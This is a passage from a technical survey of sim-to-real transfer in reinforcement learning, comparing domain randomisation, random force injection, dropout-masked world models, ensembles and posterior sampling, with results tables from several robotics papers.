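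They also trained recurrent policies with one source of randomness removed at a time. Success on the real arm fell from 89% to 64% without randomised masses for the arm's parts, and to 48% without randomised puck friction. The largest drops came from removing the two sources that varied at every step. Success was 29% with a fixed time between actions and 25% without sensor noise. Each figure comes from 12 to 27 trials, but the last two drops are too large to be due to chance.

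So this well-known success of domain randomisation also depended heavily on per-step noise. The noise imitated randomness in the real system, where sensors are noisy and the controller's delays vary from one action to the next. The result doesn't show that adding more noise than the real system has would help.

### When domain randomisation provably works

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) explains theoretically why memory matters. In the simplest version, there are $M$ simulators, one of which matches the real environment exactly. At the start of each episode of $H$ steps, the program picks a simulator at random without revealing which. The analysis assumes that training finds the best policy for this setting, including policies that use the whole history of the episode. The *sim-to-real gap* is the highest return that any policy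 could get in the real environment minus the trained policy's return there.

The proof starts with a policy that is easier to analyse than the trained one. This policy first gathers evidence about which simulator it is in and then acts accordingly. Suppose it loses at most $C$ points in any simulator, compared with the best policy for that simulator. The trained policy has the highest average return, so its average loss is also at most $C$, and its losses over all $M$ simulators total at most $MC$. None of these losses is negative, so the loss in the one simulator that matches reality is also at most $MC$.

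What remains is to find a policy with a small $C$. If any two simulators differ clearly in at least one state and action, a policy can identify the right one fairly quickly, and the gap grows only with a power of the logarithm of $H$. If some simulators are almost indistinguishable, the bound is

$$\text{Gap} = O\left(D\sqrt{M^3 H\log(MH)}\right).$$

Here $D$ is an upper limit on the average number of steps the agent needs to get from any state to any other using the fastest strategy. The loss per step shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{H}$, so over a long enough episode the policy performs almost as well as one designed for the real environment. If the policy has no memory, its loss per step may never shrink in the worst case, because it cannot use what it has seen to tell the simulators apart.

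Chen and colleagues show that some limit on $D$ is necessary. If a mistake can be permanent, the agent may not survive long enough to find out which simulator it is in, and the gap can grow in proportion to $H$. The Take Cover task violates this condition because a dead agent cannot return to play, as does a robot-hand task in which dropping the object ends the episode.

The bound is also too loose to predict results on real robots. With $M = 10$ and $D = 10$, and ignoring the unknown constant, the bound is smaller than the largest possible loss only for episodes longer than about 1.7 million steps, whereas Peng and colleagues trained on episodes of 100 steps. The theory explains why memory can help, but not how much it should have helped on their task.

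For parameters with a continuous range, such as friction, a similar bound holds if simulators close to reality give the policy similar returns. The main term in this bound is divided by the probability of drawing a simulator close to reality, which can be tiny when there are many parameters. If each of 67 parameters independently has a 50% chance of landing close enough to its real value, they all do so in about one episode in $10^{20}$. Randomising more parameters is therefore not automatically safer, although training can still work in practice because many parameters hardly affect the task and a policy can generalise between simulators.

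### Random forces instead of random parameters

Valassakis and colleagues tested a much simpler method on a real robot arm. *Random force injection* leaves the simulator's parameters fixed and adds a random force to each moving part at every time step. The forces are independent and average zero, so this is per-step noise in the dynamics. The designer only has to choose how large the forces can be, which took 7 to 13 settings depending on the task, compared with 31 to 67 parameters for domain randomisation.

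The arm had three tasks. In reaching, it had to bring its tip within 1 cm of a target. In pushing, it had to slide a puck across a table to within 3 cm of a goal. In sliding, it had to tilt a plate so that an object slid to a goal without falling off. Valassakis and colleagues first adjusted the simulated arm to match recordings of the real one, and all the methods started from this version. Another method, RFI+, combined the random forces with observation noise and delays.

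The table shows real-world results for policies without memory. Each reaching and pushing figure comes from 21 trials, and each sliding figure from 7.

| Randomness in training | Reaching success | Pushing success | Sliding success | Object fell off the plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 19% | 0% | 100% |
| Random parameters, once per episode | 62% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Random forces, every step | 86% | 81% | 14% | 57% |
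| Random forces with observation noise and delays | 71% | 38% | 0% | 14% |

Random forces had the highest success rate on all three tasks, but their lead was clear only in pushing. In reaching, they led random parameters by about 1.8 standard errors. In sliding, they led by a single success, and the policy trained with them dropped the object in four of its seven trials. The policy trained with random parameters never dropped the object, but it never reached the goal either. Valassakis and colleagues conclude that random forces did at least as well as random parameters, and they found no clear winner when comparing returns instead of success rates.

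Part of the difference in pushing performance arose before the policies were transferred to the real arm. The policy trained with random parameters succeeded in only 55% of trials in its own simulator, whereas the one trained with random forces succeeded in 100%. Domain randomisation had made the training task so hard that the policy had not mastered it. With different parameter ranges or longer training, it might have done better on the real arm too.

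Valassakis and colleagues did only limited tuning for each method. They first guessed the ranges, then ran a simple hand-written policy on the real arm and in simulation, and adjusted the ranges until the two sets of movements varied by similar amounts. After training, they allowed at most two further rounds of adjustment based on real results. Tuning the random parameters took several days and used these extra rounds, while tuning the random forces took a few hours and didn't need them.

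The experiment therefore compares what the methods achieve with modest effort rather than the best each can do. This is a fair test for someone with a new robot and only a week to work on it, since 67 interacting parameters are hard to adjust by hand, but it is weaker evidence about a well-funded project. The results also include no measure of spread across repeated training runs, a weakness shared by Ha and Schmidhuber's comparison between temperatures.

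Memory did not help here. With random parameters, a recurrent policy succeeded in 14% of real reaching trials, compared with 62% for the policy without memory. With random forces, the recurrent policy succeeded in 10% and the policy without memory in 86%. The second result is less surprising, because random forces leave no hidden parameter to infer, but memory still should not have hurt performance. Both recurrent policies had succeeded in at least 99% of simulated trials.

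Valassakis and colleagues suggest that the episodes may have been too short for a policy to learn much about the dynamics. But their reaching and pushing episodes lasted 60 and 80 decisions, not much shorter than the 100 in Peng and colleagues' training. Memory may instead have given the policy more ways to fit the simulator's quirks, just as access to M's memory may have helped Ha and Schmidhuber's controller find its exploit. Nobody tested this explanation. Valassakis and colleagues also tried networks that explicitly estimated the simulator's parameters, with an average error of 11% to 13% of the range. Different sets of parameters can produce the same movement, so it is sometimes impossible to determine the correct ones.

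### The OpenAI hand

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to one target orientation after another. Before randomising anything, they used recordings of the real hand to adjust 264 parameters of the simulator. They then trained the policy, which had recurrent memory, on about 6,000 processor cores.

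Their simulator mixed both kinds of randomness, sometimes in a single measurement. It added two errors to the block's observed position, one with a standard deviation of 5 mm, drawn once per episode, and one with a standard deviation of 1 mm, redrawn at every step. The first imitates a badly placed tracking marker and the second imitates a jittery sensor.

Andrychowicz and colleagues tested which randomisations mattered by training separate policies, each with one group of randomisations removed, and running each policy ten times on the real hand. The score is the number of targets reached in a row, up to 50.

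| Training environment | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Everything randomised | 13 | 18.8 |
| No observation noise | 8.5 | 15.1 |
| No randomised physics | 2 | 3.5 |
| No unmodelled effects | 2 | 3.5 |
| Nothing randomised | 0 | 1.1 |
| Everything randomised, using cameras | 11.5 | 15.2 |
| No observation noise, using cameras | 3.5 | 5.9 |

"Randomised physics" means drawing masses, friction, damping, motor strength and similar parameters at random once per episode. Removing this randomisation reduced the median from 13 to 2, even though the simulator still contained random forces and other per-step noise. Per-step noise therefore did not make up for the lack of random parameters here, which seems to contradict Valassakis and colleagues.

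But the two experiments used random forces differently. In the hand experiment, the forces acted only on the block, and in a typical episode they occurred at a small fraction of time steps. Andrychowicz and colleagues intended them as a supplement and did not tune them to work alone. The experiment shows that these forces could not replace random parameters, but stronger forces on every joint might have done better.

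"Unmodelled effects" also covers more than per-step noise. The group includes random forces, random errors in the motors' movements, slack in the tendons, delayed actions and temporary loss of a tracking marker. The program set once per episode which motors had a delay and how much slack each joint had. The drop from 13 to 2 therefore shows that the group as a whole mattered, but not whether the per-step or lasting effects were responsible.

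When an accurate motion-tracking system located the block, the median was lower without observation noise, but single runs varied too much for ten trials to establish a difference. With cameras, which are less accurate, removing the noise reduced the median from 11.5 to 3.5. This fits the general pattern that noise helps when it resembles an error the real system makes.

Memory appeared to help much more than it did for Valassakis and colleagues. The recurrent policy had a median of 13, against 3.5 for a policy without memory. In a simulator without randomisation, policies with and without memory learned equally well, so the benefit seems to come from adapting to the varied dynamics. After the policy had handled a simulated block for five seconds, its memory contained enough information to predict correctly in 80% of cases whether the block was larger or smaller than average. This is good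 evidence that the policy inferred at least one hidden parameter. The real-world comparison is less certain, because Andrychowicz and colleagues tested these policies at different times on a robot that often needed repairs.

With randomisation, the policy needed about 100 years of simulated experience, or 50 hours of computing time, to learn the task as well as it did without randomisation in about 3 years, or 1.5 hours. Even then, it reached a median of 50 targets in simulation but only 13 on the real hand. A sphere was harder, and the hand managed only a few rotations in a row. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that they had not randomised any parameter connected with rolling.

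### Walking robots

Research on walking robots has not settled the question either. Xie, Da and colleagues say in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* that earlier conclusions about the role of dynamics randomisation sometimes conflict. Their own findings with a four-legged robot differed from those of previous work on the same robot.

*Learning and Deploying Robust Locomotion Policies with Minimal Dynamics Randomization* (Campanaro, Gangapurwala and colleagues, 2024) extends random force injection and argues that random forces can imitate the effect of random parameters. The extended version adds a random bias to the noise and has only two settings to tune. Because the bias doesn't average out from step to step, the method adds a simple form of lasting error to the per-step noise, without randomising a long list of physical parameters.

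Many recent designs combine the two approaches. *Learning Robotic Policy with Imagined Transition* (2025) randomises a four-legged robot's mass, ground friction, motor strength and delays, and also applies external forces. *CAP* (2026), which trains a humanoid robot, includes random forces of up to 50 newtons in each direction, drawn every eight control steps. If each force lasts until the next draw, it falls between per-step noise and a parameter fixed for the whole episode. *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (2024) reports that random pushes of varying length can make a two-legged robot more robust, but that their settings are hard to choose and complicate training.

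The most informative recent comparison is *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026). It first shows that changing any physical parameter of a simulated robot has the same effect as adding an extra torque, or turning force, at its joints. The simulator's equations determine how this torque depends on the robot's state. Domain randomisation therefore draws a random torque function from the limited family that those equations allow. For example, it cannot make a robot's joints springy if the simulator has no equation for springy joints.

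Cha and colleagues draw the function from a broader family instead. At the start of each episode, the program fills a small neural network with random weights $\phi$ and never trains it. The network $f_\phi$ turns the robot's state $s$ into an extra torque

$$\tau_\phi(s) = \sigma\tanh\big(f_\phi(s)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ sets the maximum, 50 newton-metres in their experiments. The robot gets the same extra torque whenever it returns to the same state in an episode, so the disturbance follows a hidden rule that a policy with memory might infer. In the terms of the earlier derivation this is domain randomisation, although the random parameters no longer have a physical meaning.

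The experiments compared this method with ordinary random parameters and with extended random force injection, on a humanoid robot 180 cm tall. The speeds in the table are for a target of 0.8 metres per second.

| Simulated test | Random parameters | Extended random forces | Random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success within the random-parameter training ranges | 94.1% | 82.3% | 99.7% |
| Success with wider ranges and varied friction | 89.5% | 77.9% | 98.4% |
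| Speed with normal physics | 0.42 m/s | 0.72 m/s | 0.83 m/s |
| Speed with springs added to the joints | 0.00 m/s | 0.06 m/s | 0.36 m/s |
| Policies still walking after 60 s on soft, rough ground | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Of the two older methods, random parameters did better in the first two tests, which mostly varied the same things as training with random parameters, while random forces did better on soft, rough ground, which neither method had included in training. Random forces also gave a higher speed with springy joints, but both policies had practically stopped moving in that test. The policy trained with random parameters walked at only about half the target speed even with normal physics, so the springs were not the only cause of its failure there.

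On the real robot, all three methods performed similarly on a laboratory floor. On a soft gym mat 6 cm thick, every policy trained with random parameters fell. Some policies trained with random forces crossed the mat, while others fell or veered badly off course. All policies trained with random networks succeeded.

These results suggest that training with errors that last a whole episode helps a policy, provided the errors are varied enough to resemble problems the designer did not anticipate. The evidence comes from one robot, with a few training runs per method, and from the group that invented the winning method. That method also trained the policy's memory to reconstruct hidden quantities, including the injected torques, and this may account for part of its advantage.

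All these comparisons used simulators that engineers built from the laws of physics. A learned world model has no friction coefficient or joint damping to vary, so randomising it once per episode requires drawing something else at random, such as the dropout masks that Wellmer and Kwok used.

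## Randomising a learned model with dropout masks and ensembles

A neural world model has only its weights to vary, and changing them at random would usually ruin the predictions rather than produce a plausible variant of the same game. Training several networks on the same recordings can produce plausible variants, but each additional network requires more computation. Wellmer and Kwok reduce the computation by training one network and switching off different parts of it at random, so that each combination of remaining parts acts as a slightly different simulator.

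### How Dropout's Dream Land works

The method relies on *dropout*, a standard form of regularisation. While a network trains, the program switches off each unit with probability $p$ and multiplies the outputs of the remaining units by $1/(1-p)$ to compensate. The pattern of units that are off is called a *mask*. Dropout keeps the network from depending on any single unit and trains many different subsets of its units to make reasonable predictions. Normally, dropout stops when training ends, and the whole network makes the predictions.

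In Dropout's Dream Land, M is a type of recurrent network that computes four weighted sums at every step. With masks, the first of them is

$$\mathbf{i}_t = W_{xi}(\mathbf{x}_t \odot \mathbf{m}_{xi}) + W_{hi}(\mathbf{h}_{t-1} \odot \mathbf{m}_{hi}) + \mathbf{b}_i.$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_t$ contains the latent vector and the action, $\mathbf{h}_{t-1}$ is M's memory, $\mathbf{m}_{xi}$ and $\mathbf{m}_{hi}$ are masks of zeros and ones, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The other three sums have their own masks. In Take Cover, this gives 4 × (64 + 512) = 2,304 mask entries that can be zero. The masks never zero the action, because an action of zero could itself mean something, such as moving left.

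The rest of the procedure follows Ha and Schmidhuber's, with dropout added at two points:

1. M trains on the recordings with a dropout rate of 5%. The program draws a mask for each recorded sequence and keeps it until the sequence ends.
2. CMA-ES evolves the controller in the dream with dropout still on, now at 10%. The program draws a new mask at every step, so about 230 of the 2,304 switches are off at any time.
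3. Every 25 generations, the best controller plays another 1,024 dream rollouts. After 2,000 generations, the controller with the highest average in these extra rollouts goes into the real game.
4. In the real game, dropout is off and M only supplies its memory as an input to the controller.

The first two steps use masks differently. M was trained with each mask held fixed for a whole sequence, a practice Wellmer and Kwok call critically important for training recurrent networks. In the dream, M updates its memory under one mask and reads it under another, which never happened during training.

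### Why averaging over masks is different

*Monte-Carlo dropout* also keeps dropout on after training, but runs the network several times with different masks and combines the results. Researchers often use it to measure uncertainty. For example, *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) runs a world model with ten masks and uses the variance of the predictions to decide when to end a rollout.

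If the program instead passes the average prediction on to the next step, the controller trains in a single environment again. Suppose half the masks predict that a fireball will veer left and half predict that it will veer right. The average prediction sends it straight ahead every time, so the controller learns nothing about the left and right paths. The controller can also exploit any error that remains in the average, because that error is present at every step.

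Wellmer and Kwok tested this version with ten masks per step, averaging M's memory as well as its predictions. It did slightly worse than an ordinary world model in Take Cover and no better than random play in CarRacing.

### Results in the two games

In Ha and Schmidhuber's CarRacing experiment, the controller trained in the real environment. Wellmer and Kwok trained theirs entirely in the dream, so M also had to predict rewards. Their recordings came from an expert driver that averaged 885 points, with 10% of its play replaced by a random policy. A random policy alone would rarely have got far round the track.

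The table shows real scores. The number after each ± is the standard deviation across rollouts of one controller. The Take Cover scores come from 1,000 rollouts and the CarRacing scores from 100.

| Training environment | Take Cover | CarRacing |
|---|---|---|
| None (random policy) | 210 ± 108 | −53 ± 41 |
| Ordinary world model | 849 ± 499 | 388 ± 157 |
| Average over ten masks | 798 ± 464 | −53 ± 32 |
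| Dropout only while M trained | – | −36 ± 20 |
| Dropout's Dream Land | 933 ± 552 | 610 ± 267 |

The gain in Take Cover is 84 frames, or 10%. That is about 3.6 standard errors for these two controllers, but, as with the temperature results, there is only one controller per method. If scores varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 60 frames, the gain would be less than one standard error. The score is also below the 1,092 frames that Ha and Schmidhuber reported at a temperature of 1.15, which Wellmer and Kwok could not reproduce.

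The CarRacing gain of 222 points is much more convincing. It would still be two standard errors even if the standard deviation of scores between training runs were 75 points. However, the dream-trained controller drove much worse than the expert whose recordings it depended on.

The most informative comparison is between the last two rows, where M trained with 5% dropout and the difference is whether dropout stayed on in the dream. The controller scored 610 with dropout on, but was barely better than random play with dropout off. A more accurate model can't explain the gain, because training with dropout made M's predictions of new CarRacing recordings worse (a loss of 3.57, compared with 3.10 without dropout).

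Wellmer and Kwok suspect that the ordinary dream was easier to exploit, and that a controller that has to succeed under many masks can't rely on the errors of one network. The results fit this explanation, but they compare the methods only by their scores in the real environment. Without the matching dream scores, a reader can't tell whether the failed controllers had exploited errors in the dream or had trained in a dream that was useless for some other reason.

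### New masks at every step or once per episode

Wellmer and Kwok also tried drawing one dropout mask at the start of each dream episode and keeping it until the end. They tested this on a version of CarRacing that assumes every track has 289 tiles, which makes the reward easier to predict.

| Masks in the dream | Take Cover | CarRacing (fixed tile count) |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary world model) | 849 ± 499 | 399 ± 135 |
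| One per episode | 786 ± 469 | 601 ± 197 |
| New at every step | 933 ± 552 | 625 ± 289 |
| New at every step, M trained without dropout | 339 ± 90 | −43 ± 52 |

The last row shows that M must be trained with dropout for masks to turn it into a set of usable simulators. Otherwise, removing units changes the simulated game so much that practising in it hardly helps.

The controller trained with a new mask at every step scored higher in both games than the one trained with one mask per episode, but the gap in CarRacing was only 0.7 standard errors. In that game, using one mask per episode gave about 90% of the improvement over the ordinary world model that redrawing the mask at every step gave. In Take Cover, the controller trained with one mask per episode did worse than the one trained with no masks.

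Wellmer and Kwok argue that redrawing the dropout mask helps because the controller meets over a thousand times as many masks, each of which counts as a different environment. Their method differs in this respect from raising the temperature, which in their view makes a dream more uncertain but still creates only one environment.

That distinction doesn't hold for masks redrawn at every step. Redrawing the masks this often produces a single noisy environment, as raising the temperature does, provided that the state includes M's memory as well as the latent vector. Redrawing a simulator's parameters at every step also produces a single noisy environment. Only the version with one mask per episode is strictly domain randomisation, and it scored lower.

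Temperature stretches each predicted distribution by the same percentage, so a very confident false prediction stays almost as confident. Dropout differs because a mask can move the prediction itself, by an amount that depends on the state and on how much M relies on the dropped units there. If predictions vary most between masks where recordings are scarce, as uncertainty estimates based on dropout assume, the dream is noisiest where M is likely to be least accurate. Masks also change the predicted reward and the predicted chance of death, which temperature did not affect in Ha and Schmidhuber's setup, and they disturb M's memory, so one mask can affect many later steps.

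Dropout also works with any neural simulator, whereas temperature works only with those that output a probability distribution. Wellmer and Kwok give the example of GameGAN, a network that generates game frames directly and has no obvious place for a temperature.

It is unclear why strict domain randomisation did worse in Take Cover. Two possible explanations have not been tested. The first is that CMA-ES ranked the candidates less reliably. Each candidate played 16 rollouts per generation, so with one mask per episode its score depended on only 16 masks, and a mediocre candidate could outrank better ones if its masks happened to be easy. With new masks at every step, each rollout averaged over hundreds. The second explanation is that the controller, a single layer of weights, was too simple to identify the current mask and adapt to it.

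### Ensembles of separate networks

Wellmer and Kwok also compared dropout with using a population of world models, which takes more computation, but they had the resources for only two models. In CarRacing, a controller that trained with one of the two models per episode averaged 402 points, about the same as the 388 for a single model. When the program switched between the models at random at every step, the controller scored −77, worse than random play.

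Wellmer and Kwok attribute the second failure to the models' memories. Recurrent networks trained separately store information in different ways, so neither can use what the other has stored. Masked versions of a single network share their weights, so their memories remain roughly compatible. Switching therefore failed for a reason that has little to do with ensembles in general, and two models are too few to judge what an ensemble can do.

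The problem disappears if the models predict physical quantities such as joint angles and velocities, because any network can continue from another's prediction. Kurutach and colleagues used such an ensemble to train simulated robots. Their networks were trained on the same data and differed only in their initial weights and the order of the data. At every step of a simulated rollout, the program picked one network at random to predict the next state. Each network was deterministic, so the simulated dynamics were noisy only where the networks disagreed.

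When a policy for a swimming robot was trained on a single network, its predicted return rose during each round of training while its real return fell. Performance improved steadily as the number of networks grew from 1 to 5, 10 and 20, especially on the harder tasks. Some of this improvement probably came from also using the ensemble to decide when to stop training, which happened when fewer than 70% of the networks predicted that the policy was still getting better.

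Kurutach and colleagues also compared ways of drawing from an ensemble of five networks. Picking a new network at every step was the most reliable across tasks. Keeping one network for a whole episode allowed the policy to overfit to one or more of the networks. Using the mean or median of the five predictions did not prevent overfitting either, and on HalfCheetah, a running robot, performance declined late in training. Like the average over dropout masks, the mean gives the policy one fixed set of errors to learn.

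Switching networks at every step can stop exploits that would succeed if the network changed only once per episode. Suppose a sound policy earns 100 points under all five networks, while an exploit earns 1,000 under one network and nothing under the others. With one network per episode, the exploit averages 200 points, twice as many as the sound policy. If the program instead picks a network at random at every step, an exploit that needs ten steps in a row under the faulty network succeeds about once in ten million attempts. An exploit that needs only one step under the faulty network would survive, as would one that relies on an error all five networks share.

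The policy in these tests had no memory, so it could not have benefited much from keeping the same network throughout a rollout. Switching networks at every step has the same drawback as redrawing noise at every step, which is that a real robot with one lasting difference from the model may drift further from the predictions than any training rollout did.

Chua and colleagues named the two schemes TS1 and TS∞ in their planning method, PETS, which simulates 20 copies of the current state under each candidate plan. In TS1, each copy switches to a randomly chosen network at every step, while in TS∞ it keeps the same network throughout. TS∞ reflects the real dynamics, which are unknown but don't change from step to step. It also separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Differences between copies that use the same network come from randomness in the environment, and differences between the networks'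 averages come from ignorance of the dynamics.

In the PETS experiments, the choice between these and other ways of simulating uncertainty made only a small difference to the results. The type of model mattered more, and ensembles of probabilistic networks did best on all but the simplest task. But PETS replans from the real state at every step instead of training a policy, so simulation errors have little time to build up. The results therefore provide little evidence about policies trained entirely inside a model.

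*Practical Probabilistic Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) combines dropout with this kind of planning. On a task where a robot arm pushes an object, its method reached a set level of performance in 39% fewer episodes than PETS, averaged over three training runs. So dropout can compete with an explicit ensemble in planning, at least in how much real experience it needs.

### Changing the dynamics and telling the policy how

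In *Augmented World Models Facilitate Zero-Shot Dynamics Generalization From a Single Offline Environment*, Ball, Lu and colleagues (2021) deliberately change a learned model's predictions, whereas masks and ensembles produce variants that the designer doesn't choose. They wanted a policy that would still work after the robot changed, for example by becoming heavier, although all their recordings came from the original robot.

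If the learned model predicts that the state will change by $\delta_t$, the altered model moves it to

$$s_{t+1} = s_t + z \odot \delta_t,$$

where each coordinate of $z$ is a random number from a fixed range. A value of 0.8 makes that part of the state change 20% less than predicted. The program draws a new $z$ for every transition, but it also gives $z$ to the policy as an extra input. The policy can therefore learn a different response for each $z$, whereas hidden noise would force it to settle on one compromise.

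On the changed robot, $z$ is unknown, so the policy needs an estimate. During the test episode, the program fits a simple linear model to the robot's actual movements. For each coordinate, it estimates $z$ by dividing the change that the linear model predicts by the change that the original world model predicts. The linear model becomes accurate in fewer than 100 steps, and the method needs no rewards from the changed robot.

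Multiplying both the current and the next state by random numbers gave worse results than no randomisation. Multiplying only the next state helped somewhat, and multiplying the change in state helped most.

Ball and colleagues tested the full method on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, with up to 49 combinations of mass and joint damping. They compared it with MOPO, which trains a policy in a learned ensemble and subtracts a penalty from the reward where the model is uncertain. Their method builds on MOPO by keeping this penalty and adding the altered dynamics. Its average return was higher than MOPO's for all eight combinations of robot and data set, and the difference was statistically significant for five. The largest gain was on Walker2d with a mixture of mediocre and expert recordings, where the return rose from 1,062 to 2,521.

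Most of the benefit seems to come from the randomised training, and less from estimating $z$. In one comparison on HalfCheetah, estimating $z$ added about 80 points on average to returns in the thousands. It raised the return of a four-legged robot with one disabled leg from 1,572 to 1,680. When parts of HalfCheetah's body became larger, though, a policy that assumed $z = 1$ scored 5,194, compared with 4,968 for one that estimated $z$. Ball and colleagues suggest that such changes may not simply scale the predicted movement, or may be too complicated for a linear model.

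These tests changed the real robot, but the same training should help if the robot stays the same and the model is wrong by a similar factor. It can't help with an event that the model leaves out completely, because when the model predicts zero change in a coordinate, multiplying that prediction by any number still gives zero.

### Training across a posterior of world models

A limited set of recordings is usually compatible with many models. In Bayesian statistics, a *posterior* is a probability distribution over these models that gives more weight to those that fit the data better. Training a policy to maximise its average return over the posterior, with one model drawn for each episode, is the same problem as domain randomisation, except that the data rather than a designer determine the range of simulators.

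Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, approximate the posterior with 100 networks. Each rollout uses one network throughout, and the policy's memory can span the whole episode. A rollout ends early if the networks' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the recorded data.

Their simplest example is a slot machine with two levers and 100 plays. The recordings cover only the first lever, which pays out half the time, so the networks' predictions are similar for that lever but vary widely for the second. A policy trained across all the networks learns to try the second lever a few times and keep pulling it if it pays well, because it loses little if the lever is worse and gains a lot if it is better. This works only if each episode uses a single network. If the network changed at every play, the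 policy would gain nothing from testing the second lever.

The next table shows average scores on four groups of simulated robot tasks, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The last two groups leave out tasks on which the method scored zero.

| Tasks | 100 networks | 20 networks | 5 networks | 100 networks, policy without memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running (D4RL data) | 80.1 | 71.6 | 65.9 | 75.8 |
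| Walking and running (NeoRL data) | 64.7 | 60.3 | 59.8 | 66.8 |
| Robot hand | 42.2 | 30.0 | 32.6 | 36.4 |
| Maze | 43.2 | 33.2 | 28.8 | 1.3 |

A larger ensemble did best in every group, which suggests that the two models in Wellmer and Kwok's population were far too few. The number of networks also affects the disagreement estimate used to end rollouts, so greater variety among the simulators may not be the only reason larger ensembles did better. Memory was essential in the mazes but made little difference on the NeoRL tasks.

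The method was competitive with approaches that penalise uncertainty, but not better on average. It had the best mean score on 7 of 33 data sets. It did well when the recordings showed poor or varied behaviour, and was weak when they covered only a narrow range. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings for each data set by checking the policy's score in the true environment, which is common on these benchmarks but impossible for someone who has only recordings.

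Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, describe both ways of drawing from the posterior but concentrate on drawing a new model at every step. They choose from ten networks, picking network $T$ with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta F(T)}$, where $F(T)$ measures how badly the network's predictions fit the current value estimates and $\beta$ sets how strongly $F(T)$ affects the probability. They also penalise the policy for moving far from the behaviour in the recordings.

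On 18 D4RL data sets, the method averaged 91.2, compared with 88.2 for the best earlier method tested. Giving all ten networks equal weight lowered the score on every data set, by 2% to 68%.

It's doubtful how much of this success comes from variety among the models. Lin and colleagues report the effective number of networks, which would be 10 if all had equal weight. At their chosen setting, it was between 1.3 and 2.0 on HalfCheetah, so the program was effectively using only one or two networks there. On one Hopper data set it was about 7. The weights also depend on how well each network agrees with the value estimates, not on how well it predicts recorded outcomes. If the value estimates are too high, a network with the same optimistic error could gain weight. The models' predicted returns did stay above the real ones throughout training, although the real returns also kept improving.

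Both papers report results for the same 12 combinations of robot and recorded behaviour. Lin and colleagues' method, which redraws the model at every step, averages 84.0, and Ni and colleagues' averages 80.1. The whole difference comes from one data set, Hopper with medium-quality recordings, where the scores were 108.5 and 54.2. Without it, the averages are 81.7 and 82.5. The methods also differ in their policies, weights and penalties, so a fair test would have to change only how often the program draws a new model.

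## Regularising the model, the value function or the use of the model

On the Hopper data set where Ni and colleagues' method scored lower than Lin and colleagues', Ni and colleagues raised their score from 54.2 to 105.8 by subtracting points from the reward wherever their networks' predictions disagreed. This closed nearly all of the gap, so how often each program drew a new model was probably not the main cause. The penalty is a form of regularisation that leaves the simulator's predictions unchanged but gives the policy less reward in unfamiliar parts of the simulator. Other forms constrain the model while it learns from recordings, or constrain the value network that estimates future returns.

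### Constraining the model's weights and predictions

*Weight decay*, the standard precaution against overfitting, adds the squared size of the weights $\theta$ to the quantity that training minimises:

$$-\sum_{n} \log \hat{T}_\theta(s_{n+1} \mid s_n, a_n) + \lambda\|\theta\|^2.$$

Large weights let a prediction change abruptly between neighbouring states, so weight decay can remove some of the narrow false peaks that a policy might exploit. Where there are no recordings, weight decay only favours a smoother prediction, which may be just as wrong.

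Weight decay can even make a policy more fragile. In the control problem $x' = x + bu$ with a true action strength of $b = 1$, a least-squares fit with $\lambda$ equal to a quarter of the sum of the squared recorded actions shrinks the estimate of $b$ to 0.8. The best controller for this model has a gain of 1.25, which keeps the real system stable only for strengths below 1.6, compared with 2 for a controller based on the correct value. Random variation in the action's strength had the opposite effect, raising the limit to 2.5.

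In Wellmer and Kwok's CarRacing test, applying dropout only while training the model did not help, and the resulting controller drove hardly better than a random one.

Limiting the size of each predicted step has clearer benefits. Ni and colleagues use *layer normalisation*, which rescales the network's $k$ internal features to form a vector of fixed length $\sqrt{k}$. The output weights $W$ can stretch this vector by at most a factor of $\|W\|$, so the average predicted state moves at most $\sqrt{k}\,\|W\|$ per step, and its distance from the start grows at most linearly with the number of steps. In a test with HalfCheetah, predictions diverged within about 10 steps without layer normalisation but stayed bounded with it. The limit blocks exploits that rely on predicted speeds or positions exploding, but not those that stay within a plausible range.

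### Adding noise to the training data

The effect of noise in the training data depends on when it is added. If the experimenter adds noise to the actions after recording and leaves the recorded outcomes unchanged, the model underestimates the actions' effect. In the one-dimensional example, noise with a quarter of the actions' variance again shrinks the fitted strength from 1 to 0.8. If the robot carries out the noisy actions, the outcomes change too, and the training data include examples of what happens after small deviations.

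Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, tested what appears to be the second kind of noise on a simulated robot arm. They started from TD-MPC2, a published world model for robot control, and retrained only the part that predicts the next latent vector. They trained one version on an expert's successful runs, another on expert runs with random noise added to each action, and a third on a uniform sweep of the workspace, using 100,000 interactions for each.

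For each test, the program changed one action and measured how much this changed the later state in the simulator, $\Delta$, and in the model's prediction, $\hat{\Delta}$. The *action perturbation* score is

$$\text{AP} = \frac{\|\hat{\Delta} - \Delta\|}{\|\Delta\|},$$

averaged with more weight on larger effects. A perfect model scores 0. A model that ignores the changed action scores 1, so anything above 1 is worse than ignoring it.

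Gaggar and colleagues report that noise improved these predictions by about 16% for pushing a cube and 48% for inserting a peg. These gains are for predictions five steps ahead, compared with the model trained on clean expert runs. The percentages match their detailed scores for the largest change in action they tested. For the smaller change in the next table, the gains are 14% and 46%.

| Task and steps ahead | State error, clean runs | State error, noisy runs | AP, clean runs | AP, noisy runs |
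|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push, 1 | 0.018 | 0.023 | 0.76 | 1.31 |
| Push, 5 | 0.039 | 0.033 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Push, 10 | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.97 | 1.31 |
| Peg, 1 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Peg, 5 | 0.154 | 0.120 | 1.39 | 0.75 |
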